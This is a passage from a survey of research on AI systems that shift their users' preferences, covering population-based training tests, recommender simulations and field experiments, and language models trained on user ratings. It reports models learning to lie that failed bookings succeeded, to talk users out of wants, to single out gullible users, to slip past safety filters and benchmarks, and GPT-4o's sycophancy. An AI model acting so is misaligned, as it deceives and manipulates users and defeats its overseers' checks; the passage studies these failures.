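Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by ½ and raises its next reward by 1, whatever it did on the previous step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. Cooperating is better for any agent that values the next reward more than half as much as the current one. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, which should make the agent ignore the next reward, so it passes the test by defecting. The names are a little misleading, since "cooperating" means giving up reward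 now to improve the conditions the agent will face later, and on a news site that could mean reshaping the readers.

Again the agents passed with ordinary training and often failed with population-based training. Failures were more common when the population was larger and the interval shorter. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well by cooperating, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

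The outer loop judges learners over a longer period than the inner loop does, but this can't fully explain the failures, because agents also failed when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperators because an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago, and so is probably collecting the benefit of that earlier cooperation. In their worked example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting, earns ½, and the outer loop copies it over another learner. A step later, the original defector is hurt by its own earlier defection, earns −½ and comes last. Defectors do well for one step and then badly, so defection has trouble spreading.

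They tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over each interval, agents failed only if the interval was longer than one step, as the longer-period explanation predicts. To test the correlation explanation, they removed the outer loop, kept the discount factor at zero and trained agents with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. Ten of the 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time.

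This happens because Q-learning averages the rewards that usually follow each action. If the agent's previous move had nothing to do with its present one, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −½, and the agent would learn to defect. But these agents repeated their favoured action most of the time, so cooperation usually followed cooperation and earned 0, while a run of defections earned −½ each. Whenever the estimate for defecting rose above the estimate for cooperating, the agent would switch, lose reward because of its own previous defection, and switch back. In some runs, agents were still switching back and forth after 50,000 steps. To get this result, Krueger and colleagues had to start the agents in a cooperative state with one artificial memory of a bad defection. Without that start, the agents always learned to defect.

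Setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee a system that ignores the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes how a more capable agent might reason its way into giving up present reward for future reward. A button gives the agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about this episode should press it. But if the agent thinks that its earlier selves reasoned as it does, it may take its own refraining as evidence that they refrained too, and conclude that it is better off not pressing. The post distinguishes myopic training, which rewards only the present, from its actual goal of myopic cognition, which it says nobody can yet define precisely.

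Carroll and colleagues note that even a system that optimizes only for the current step can gain by influencing people. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement immediately but erodes trust later. Short horizons remain a popular proposal, and *MONA* (2025) combines them with approval from a supervisor who considers long-term effects.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy for the outer loop's effect. They run several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and move each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner cooperates, or accepts a loss to make the switching target less noisy, the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy, which is a rival because the outer loop ranks learners against one another.

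If there are more copies than steps in an interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next ranking. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect one another.

In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also worked on the Q-learning agents, none of which ended up mostly cooperating.

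### The simulated news site

The unit tests contain no people or preferences, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the simulation draws a user, with more loyal types appearing more often. A small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. The user type's loyalty then changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, which is the covariate shift. The type's interest in that kind of article also increases slightly every time, which is the concept shift.

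The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time to predict clicks, with and without population-based training, and repeated this 20 times. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster. Users' interests began to drift earlier, drifted faster, and ended up further from where they started. The mix of users also changed faster, and the user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

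More accurate recommenders might cause more drift whether or not selection favours it, so comparing training methods at equal accuracy is more informative. Population-based training was associated with less shift than ordinary training below about 60% accuracy, and with more shift above it. Krueger and colleagues interpret this to mean that only fairly strong recommenders could find and use the opportunity that the outer loop revealed.

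The researchers call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality". They programmed its users to become more interested in whatever they see, so it is no evidence that real readers do. Settling that requires experiments on real recommenders. The simulation does support the narrower claim that when users respond in this way, a change in the training method can increase the drift even though the performance measure stays the same. The result also depends on some settings. It held up when the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

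Context swapping did not work here. Combined with population-based training, it did not significantly change how fast or how far users shifted, and without population-based training it mostly interfered with learning. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuited to this environment because the copies start with identical users who soon diverge, so a good recommendation in one copy may be a bad one in another.

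Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, re-ran the simulation with 100 random seeds and got a clearer but worse result. Context swapping slowed the drift in preferences at first because it slowed learning. But moving between environments also acted as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting the quirks of its training data too closely. The recommenders became more accurate, and users' preferences eventually drifted further than they did without swapping. Farquhar and colleagues add that swapping only weakens the incentive, because learners return to the same copies after a while.

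They also found that a recommender choosing articles completely at random causes some drift, since users grow to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more because it shows people the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues tried a training method that removes the incentive to change preferences, and it slowed the drift without stopping it. The remaining drift matches, in simulation, Dai's worry that well-meaning AIs could change people as a side effect.

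### From toy learners to language models

One of the designers of the unit tests later proposed trying the prisoner's dilemma on large language models, in *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, but reported no results. (HI-ADS stands for hidden incentives for auto-induced distributional shift, and a consequence-blind system is one that does not act to influence its surroundings for later gain.) The main difficulty is that the test evaluates learning algorithms, and a language model has already finished most of its learning. The tester would have to tell the model what it is trying to achieve. If this were done in a prompt, the outcome might depend on the wording. The tester could instead train the model further, rewarding only the present step, and the designer would regard a failure after that as fairly strong evidence that something was wrong with the model.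 A commenter objected that a language model might cooperate only because it was imitating a far-sighted character from its training text, and that nobody knows how to distinguish this from the model being far-sighted itself.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports a related 2026 experiment that trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against simultaneous copies of itself instead of its own past moves. A copy that cooperates loses one point and gives the other copy two. The experimenters sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each by how it would do on average against the other 15, and reinforced the answers that beat the group's average.

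If eight of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator scores about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07, so training strengthens defection, even though all 16 would score 1 if they all cooperated. After training, the model was also 3.4 times as likely, outside the games, to give causal decision theory as the correct theory of rational choice. Under that theory, an agent should consider only the effects of its own choice, so it should defect against a copy.

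This fits the ordinary-training results in the unit tests. When training compares single actions within a group, it favours actions that earn more reward on their own. Population-based training compares whole policies, and each policy's past behaviour affects its later results, so a policy can do better by giving up some reward now to make its future easier. Developers can introduce the same kind of comparison without population-based training. For example, a company might train a chatbot only on ratings of single replies, which doesn't reward it for influencing what a user will want next week. The company might then release whichever of its five versions had kept the most users after a month.

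## Recommender systems and the preferences of their users

A recommender system chooses which of the available videos, posts or songs each user sees. Most recommenders predict what a user will click, watch or like, and they learn to predict it from what users clicked, watched and liked before. This creates a loop:

1. The system shows the user a short list of items, called a slate.
2. The user picks something from it.
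3. The user's tastes may adjust a little to what the slate contained.
4. The system records the choice, revises its estimate of the user's tastes, and builds the next slate from that estimate.

Suppose a woman seems to like cookery and football about equally, and a video app puts three football clips at the top of her feed. She watches one, so the app recommends more football, and within a month football is most of what she watches. She may have preferred football all along, and the recommendations now match her taste. She may like both as much as ever but have less cookery to choose from. Or a month of watching football may have made her like it more. Her preferences have changed only in the last case, but the system's records could look the same in all three. Researchers can measure exposure (what the system showed), behaviour (what the user did) or preferences (what the user wanted), and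 a change in one doesn't establish a change in another.

### Predicting how tastes will move

Platforms used to train recommenders mostly to satisfy users' current tastes, but they increasingly use reinforcement learning to maximise longer-term engagement. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that this gives the system an incentive to exploit step 3, because it can get more engagement from users whose tastes match a large stock of content, or who like one thing strongly instead of many things mildly. They want platforms to estimate, before launching a new recommender, how it would change its users' tastes.

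Nobody can check such estimates against real people's preferences, because nobody observes those directly, so the researchers simulated the users. A simulated user has preferences $u_t$ at step $t$ and gets value $x^\top u_t$ from an item $x$. If we picture both as arrows of length 1, the value is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The chance that the user picks an item depends on how common it is in the slate and on its value:

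$$P(x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta\, x^\top u_t}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably users pick what they like best. When offered two equally common items worth 1 and 0, a user with $\beta = 1$ picks the better one 73% of the time, and a user with $\beta = 4$ picks it 98% of the time. The researchers made $\beta$ depend on the user's tastes, with a peak of 1 for tastes pointing at 80° and a peak of 4 at 270°. Users near a peak are more predictable, so a recommender can engage them more. All users started with tastes at around 130°.

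Step 3 adapts an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences. For example, someone who expects shops to sell only pears will come to like pears. In the model, users guess from the current slate what later slates will contain, and drift towards tastes that those slates would satisfy, while trying not to lose too much of what they enjoy now.

A real platform would see the slates and the choices but not the rules by which preferences change. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each to estimate a user's next preferences from their history. The choice formula turns this estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick, and training adjusts the network to improve that prediction. To predict how a new recommender would affect users, the researchers had it build a slate, used the network to simulate a choice,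 added that choice to the history, and repeated the process. The network estimated preferences nearly as well as a calculation that used the true rules. It also predicted well how preferences would develop under a recommender that had produced none of the training data.

### Safe shifts

Predicting a shift doesn't settle whether it is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad shifts by naming a few "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust and flagging a recommender whose effects differ a lot from those. Their first safe shift is no change, which they call a very crude choice, since people change their tastes all the time. Their second is the way tastes would develop if every slate were random. They use this no-AI baseline because they can't measure the one they would prefer, which is how a person's tastes would develop if the person could see all existing content and choose freely.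 Random slates aren't neutral, since users of Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site drifted somewhat even when the articles were random.

To measure how far a shift is from a safe one, the researchers take the items that the user picked and ask how much the user would have valued them with the safe tastes instead:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

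Suppose a user picks ten political videos and values each at 0.9, but would have valued each at only 0.2 with the tastes she would have developed under random slates. The distance is 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 7. If the recommender had found ten videos that suited both sets of tastes equally well, the distance would be zero, however much her tastes had changed.

The study compared recommenders with short and long optimisation horizons. It also trained a penalised version of each, which maximised the sum of three values: the value of the user's picks judged by their current tastes, by their starting tastes, and by the tastes they would have had if shown random slates. The table gives the totals, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

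| Recommender | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Random-slate tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender scored highest on current tastes, the only column that an ordinary engagement measure would capture. It did this by driving nearly all its users' tastes to one spot. The items they picked were worse than nothing when judged by the tastes they would have had under random slates. This recommender's sum is 35% lower than that of the short-horizon recommender, which pushed users in the same direction less strongly. The short-horizon sum is 40% lower than that of the penalised long-horizon recommender.

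The penalty reduced engagement by 8% compared with the short-horizon recommender and by 30% compared with the unpenalised long-horizon one. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, which fits the first comparison better than the second. A platform that already trained for long-term engagement would face the larger loss.

The 40% figure also makes the penalised recommender look better than it is, because the researchers trained it to maximise the same sum they used to rank it. The individual scores are more informative. Its users' picks were worth 6.21 by their starting tastes but only 5.28 by the tastes they had at the time, so it was partly serving tastes they no longer had. An assistant that holds Alice to her first request about unhealthy food has the same fault. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences fixed, and they see adding up several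 imperfect standards as a hedge.

A platform would have to train against the learned model of its users. The penalty still worked under that training, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for an unpenalised long-horizon recommender trained the same way. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it put the unpenalised sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. That error would have misled anyone who used the model to decide whether the worse recommender was bad enough to withhold.

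Carroll and colleagues say they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users' preferences, and that not every real setting will be like this.

### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023), a version of which had circulated since 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans studied what a standard algorithm would learn to do to users if it had the opportunity. User tampering, in their terms, is when a recommender manipulates users' opinions through its suggestions to get more engagement later. They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

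The simulated recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. It tracks how many articles it has offered from each source and how many of those the user clicked, but it has no direct information about the user's opinions. One of the five users, the "strong left" user, has a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other.

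Users' opinions change only when the recommender shows a left-wing user a right-wing article or a right-wing user a left-wing one. The user then becomes more likely to click articles from their own side. Centrists don't change. Each change multiplies the click probability by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the probability capped at 75%.

Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks now, because her chance of clicking is 10% instead of 40%. But it raises her chance of clicking each later left-wing article from 40% to 44%, so it increases total expected clicks if at least eight left-wing articles follow. Six right-wing articles in a row would raise that chance to about 71%.

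Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, the same standard method that Krueger and colleagues used in their prisoner's dilemma. It learned a strategy with three phases:

- For roughly the first quarter of the session, it offered left-wing users mainly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leanings.
- During the second quarter, it offered them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked.
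- In the second half, it offered them mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often.

The recommender treated right-wing users in the mirror-image way and simply gave centrists what they liked. It used the same strategy on new users with different starting opinions, so it had not just memorised the original five users.

The recommender gained surprisingly little by tampering. A simple alternative, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck to whichever source had done best, scored about as many points. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the tampering strategy even though a nearly equally good one was available. The small gain is also mildly reassuring, since a platform with users like these could rule out tampering without losing much.

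The weak point is the simulation's rule for how opinions change. Kasirzadeh and Evans took it from work by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) describes the field evidence as mixed, since in some experiments contact with opposing views has made people less hostile to the other side. Kasirzadeh and Evans don't claim that their rule is realistic in detail. Their simulation shows that standard training will find a way of changing users that increases its reward, if one exists, but it doesn't show whether one exists for real users.

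They also considered whether remedies for reward tampering, a similar problem, would help. In reward tampering, an agent that is still learning which outcomes count as good corrupts its own estimate so that easy outcomes count as good. The remedies they examined assume that there is a correct answer the agent's actions cannot change, so designers can remove the agent's reason to distort its estimate of that answer. A recommender's reward is one point per click, and nothing has corrupted it. The user has changed instead, so there is no fixed answer to go back to. Most of the remedies also require that the user's hidden opinions leave no trace in the information the agent works from, but a recommender works from the user's clicks and could not learn anything without them.

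In principle, one remedy could carry over. Designers would model the user's preferences at the start and reward the recommender for the engagement this model predicts, whatever the user actually does. But if the user later takes up politics on her own, the recommender will still show her almost no political content. Fixing this would require a way to tell changes that the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway. Kasirzadeh and Evans credit Carroll and colleagues with some progress on that and conclude that there is no quick fix, which does not rule out a fix altogether.

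### A bedtime campaign that kept people up

Researchers can simulate users for any length of time, but the results depend on assumptions about people. Field studies observe real people, but usually briefly and only as far as platforms allow, as *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies an experiment by one of China's largest short-video platforms. In 2022, the platform recorded 28 celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. For a week, it ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users, until each had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

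About 18% of the treated group received a clip, compared with 2% of the others. The treated group then used the app 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall. The boost ended after a week, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. The increase in overall use lasted about six weeks.

Luo and colleagues attribute this large effect from one clip of under 30 seconds to the recommender. They think it had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content, so it rarely showed them any and rarely received the clicks that would have corrected this estimate. The campaign broke this loop by making it show something new. Consistent with this, the mix of content in the treated group's feeds stayed different after the campaign. Games rose from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%, a relative increase of 3.9%. Anime and sport also gained share, while books, cars and news lost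 it. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content before the experiment gained the most. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest effect on users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates were in that direction, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The experiment measured exposure and behaviour. Luo and colleagues interpret the results as the system discovering tastes that users already had, but it could also have created some of them. They found that users became more likely to watch what the system showed them in almost every category. They think this is most likely because the system got better at picking videos within each category, but they cannot fully rule out that users became more attached to the app. It is hard to tell from the platform's records whether someone has just come to like celebrity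 gossip or always liked it but had never seen any.

### Feeds and political attitudes

To find out whether people themselves have changed, researchers have to ask them. The largest experiments that did so were about politics. Andrew Guess and colleagues ran one with Meta during the 2020 US election, showing some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of the order the algorithm chose. These users were on the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes.

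*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment from the same project. For three months, the researchers cut the share of 23,377 users' feeds that came from friends, pages and groups with similar politics from 54% to 36%. Sources with no clear leaning filled most of the gap. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims, and the results rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Participants interacted less with like-minded sources in total, but they were more likely than the control group to react to a like-minded post when they saw one, so a few months with fewer such posts evidently hadn't reduced their interest in them.

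The null result has several possible explanations. Only about 7% of what the median user saw was political, and people rarely change their minds in the middle of a presidential campaign. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and an increase might have had a larger effect.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether slanted video recommendations change people's opinions. It reports four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, in which 8,883 people used a copy of YouTube. In three of them, people watched up to five videos and chose each from four recommendations. Some people got a balanced list, in which two of the four agreed with the video they had just seen, and others got a slanted list, in which three did. The slanted list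 changed what people chose, but by no more than if they had chosen from it at random. It had no detectable effect on most measures of opinion, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth experiment gave people increasingly extreme videos to watch. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, so these experiments provide little evidence about the effect of years of use.

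Years of use may matter a great deal. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that an algorithm may already have influenced whom people follow, and that temporarily demoting some posts in an experiment doesn't undo this. Participants also keep interacting with people whose feeds haven't been changed.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this kind of lasting influence. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to use either its algorithmic or its chronological feed for about seven weeks. Because 24% already used the chronological feed, the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

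Switching it on moved people's views to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They also started following more conservative activists. Switching it off changed none of this. Neither change affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

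The algorithmic feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one (17% against 15%) and far fewer posts from news outlets (11% against 27%). Gauthier and colleagues think people who follow an activist because of the algorithm keep seeing that activist's posts after switching it off. This would explain why switching it off had no effect, and perhaps also Guess's null result. But the researchers did not assign people's original feeds, so those who had chosen the chronological feed may have been more easily influenced in ways the survey didn't record.

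Other researchers have tried to change attitudes on purpose. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to rearrange the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US election. It tested five alternative rankings, such as one that promoted compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted outrage. On average, these narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, or about two and a half years of growth at the recent rate of about 0.6 degrees a year. An earlier experiment on X by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues had narrowed the gap by 2.1 degrees in ten days. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse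 experiences on the platforms.

| Study | Exposure | Behaviour | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Feed mix changed for at least eight weeks | More late-night use | Not measured |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content | Less interaction with it in total, more per post seen | No detectable change |
| Liu and colleagues | More slanted recommendations | More slanted choices | Little or no change |
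| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | More conservative posts | Followed more conservative activists | Policy views moved right |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | More posts from news outlets | No significant change in accounts followed | No detectable change |
| Stray and colleagues | Different rankings on three platforms | Less time on Facebook and Reddit, more on X | Slightly less hostility between parties |

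The attitudes in the last column are not quite the preferences that a recommender has an incentive to influence, since someone can change their mind about Ukraine without becoming more likely to engage with recommendations. The researchers also did not vary the recommender's objective, so they could not tell whether optimising for later engagement changes people more than optimising for only the next click. A platform could test this by randomly assigning users to a long-horizon or a short-horizon recommender and showing everyone the same mixed slate once a month. If the two groups began to choose differently from identical slates, the cause could not be a difference in the options they were shown.

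## Language models trained on their users' approval

Unlike a recommender, which can only choose among things other people have made, a chatbot writes its own material and can adapt every reply to the person reading it. If its developers train it on that person's approval, it can earn a good rating in several ways without being helpful.

Suppose a user asks a travel chatbot to book a weekend in New York, and the booking system is down. The chatbot could tell the user that New York is a brilliant choice, or falsely say that it has booked the tickets. It could also keep bringing up the weather until the user would rather stay at home and has no failed booking to complain about.

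Praising the choice is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them to please them. It leaves the user's wish to go to New York unchanged. Falsely claiming to have booked the tickets is deception, which the user will discover at the airport at the latest. Only the talk about the weather changes what the user wants. That is the failure at issue here, because a user who no longer wants a ticket has lost nothing, judged by what they now want. Most of the evidence on chatbots concerns sycophancy and deception. Sycophancy may also change what people want, though, if they keep hearing that they are right.

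### Training on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a language model on simulated users to find out what it would learn from their approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round the model talked to users played by a second language model, which also rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.

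They then adjusted the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from comparisons between pairs of answers. The adjusted model talked to new users, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

The conversations came from four kinds of environment, divided into 28 sub-environments such as gambling, theft and hotel reservations. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations, so none was repeated during training.

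| Environment | Sub-environments | What earned good ratings | How the model changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | Backing a harmful habit the user wants to indulge | Stopped discussing the consequences and encouraged the habit |
| Booking assistance | 4 | Not mentioning that a booking had failed | Stopped admitting the error, and lied or changed the subject |
| Action advice | 8 | The user trying something risky and enjoying it | Made users much more likely to try it |
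| Political questions | 4 | Agreeing strongly with the user | Went from frequent agreement to endorsing even extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some bad advice in the action conversations and a tendency to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. It also appeared when the researchers repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

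The therapy and political conversations are cases of sycophancy. In one, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of selling her pharmacy's medicine to pay for more, and said she just needed someone to tell her it was okay. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory. She had the idea before the conversation and presumably also wanted to keep her job, but the model supported the desire that would earn it a good rating.

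### Talking users out of things and into them

In the booking conversations, the model called a booking tool that always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings if the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it acted as if it had never tried to book, for instance by asking for more details. At other times it questioned whether the user should go at all, for instance by asking if they were sure about New York in this weather.

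Suppose a ticket booking fails, and the user would rate the model 3 out of 10 for reporting the error, 9 for lying that the ticket was booked, and 7 for a conversation that ends in a sensible decision to stay at home. The first two ratings depend on what the user believes has happened, while the third depends on the user no longer wanting the ticket.

Williams and colleagues counted how often the model tried to dissuade users. They did not measure whether the simulated users changed their minds, and a simulated user has no wants beyond those given in a few lines of description. A good travel agent might mention the weather too, but the model's question is suspicious because training taught it to ask when a booking had failed. Users rated that better than hearing about the error.

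The action-advice conversations resemble the argument about changing wants more closely in structure. A user who is stressed at work asks whether online bingo would be a safe way to relax. After the model replies, GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely the user is to try it, and the simulation uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. Users who go ahead have a good time and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Training scores the whole conversation, so the first reply gets credit for ratings that come after the user has decided.

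The model therefore scores better with a user who has decided to play than with one who is still wavering, and its first reply affects whether the user decides to play. This creates an incentive to influence the user, with an optimisation horizon of only two steps. The trained model acted on this incentive by leaving out the drawbacks, and the share of users who took the risky action rose sharply. These users changed their minds partly because the model withheld information, so the case involves both hiding facts and changing what users want.

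Williams and colleagues call the behavior they found "feedback gaming". They think "feedback tampering", which others had used for manipulating users into giving better feedback, suits deeper and more lasting influence, such as changes to a person's preferences or values. They think the model was mostly exploiting flaws in how users rate, without altering the users themselves, although they accept that one could describe it either way mathematically.

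### Two users in a hundred

It's unlikely that every user of a therapy chatbot would reward it for encouraging them to drink or steal, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only some users were "gameable", meaning they would rate such encouragement highly. Each conversation began with notes about the user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

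The model could learn to target gameable users even when its notes did not describe them as gullible. In a follow-up where half the users were gameable, the only clue was whether a person liked red or blue, and the model picked up the harmful behaviour faster than it had from descriptions of character. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another follow-up, all users began with identical descriptions, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the rest. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender similarly spent the first quarter of a session finding out users' political leanings.

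When 2% of users are gameable, a developer who reads 100 conversations at random would expect to find only two with such users. Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also did little to reveal the problem. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original, and even models trained only on gameable users often showed little difference.

### Two safeguards

One way Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm while keeping the benefits of user feedback was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training material. But it improved the model's benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those would have thought the model had become safer.

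The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the model could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions:

- a general instruction to spot harmful behaviour
- a longer set of written principles
- a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off
- using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do

These often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught the blatant cases, but the model learned from borderline ones that passed and still came to produce harmful replies consistently.

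The booking conversations had the most worrying result. Filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking. In the invented ratings, the filter had removed the option worth 9, leaving the one worth 7 as the best. The researchers had even told the filter that users could not see the booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive. A safeguard against lying had pushed the model towards influencing what its users wanted, which is harder to detect because each remark may be true.

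### The model's stated reasons

Intent alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, which ratings alone don't show. Williams and colleagues told a trained therapy model to reason in a private scratchpad before replying, and very insistently prompted it to examine its own motives. In its reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. One user, three days off methamphetamine, asked whether a small amount would get him through the week's shifts. The model presented the drug as his only way of keeping his job, but it also mentioned validating his beliefs to keep him coming back.

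Much of this reads like the reasoning of an assistant who means well and is terribly mistaken, and Christiano's definition would count such an assistant as aligned. The researchers don't take the reasoning at face value, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its answer, and because the same model gave the same man sound advice when the notes described him as willing to examine the effect of his addiction on his family. They think training skewed the reasoning towards whatever had earned reward, and compare this to people who build elaborate justifications for what they were already inclined to do.

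### The limits of simulated users

The researchers wrote the rules that rewarded manipulation. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for harmful choices to lead to happier conversations. They argue that only a small minority of real users would have to behave this way, since the model can learn to identify them. But they tested this with the therapy conversations, where the model agrees with what users already want. A model could probably also learn to identify people who are easily talked into or out of things, but that is an extrapolation.

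The simulations also provide little evidence about longer relationships, because each conversation lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried up to ten, but training became unstable and the models were no more harmful than before. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long-horizon training improve. They did not train on real users because it would have been expensive and, in conversations about drugs and violence, possibly unethical. They cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human judgements made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. That is evidence that models can deceive real people, but not that they can change what people want.

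### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case involved real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

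The update included the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to the model's memory, and the use of fresher data. OpenAI thought that together these had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, the company blamed itself for focusing on short-term feedback and neglecting how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

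Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. User approval is a poor test for sycophancy, since users may like a model that flatters them.

OpenAI changed several things at once rather than running a controlled experiment, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. Still, the thumbs signal plausibly had the same effect that Williams and colleagues saw in their therapy and political conversations. The model was live for only a few days, and OpenAI's account doesn't cover whether using it changed what anyone wanted.

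### Flattery and the wish to apologise

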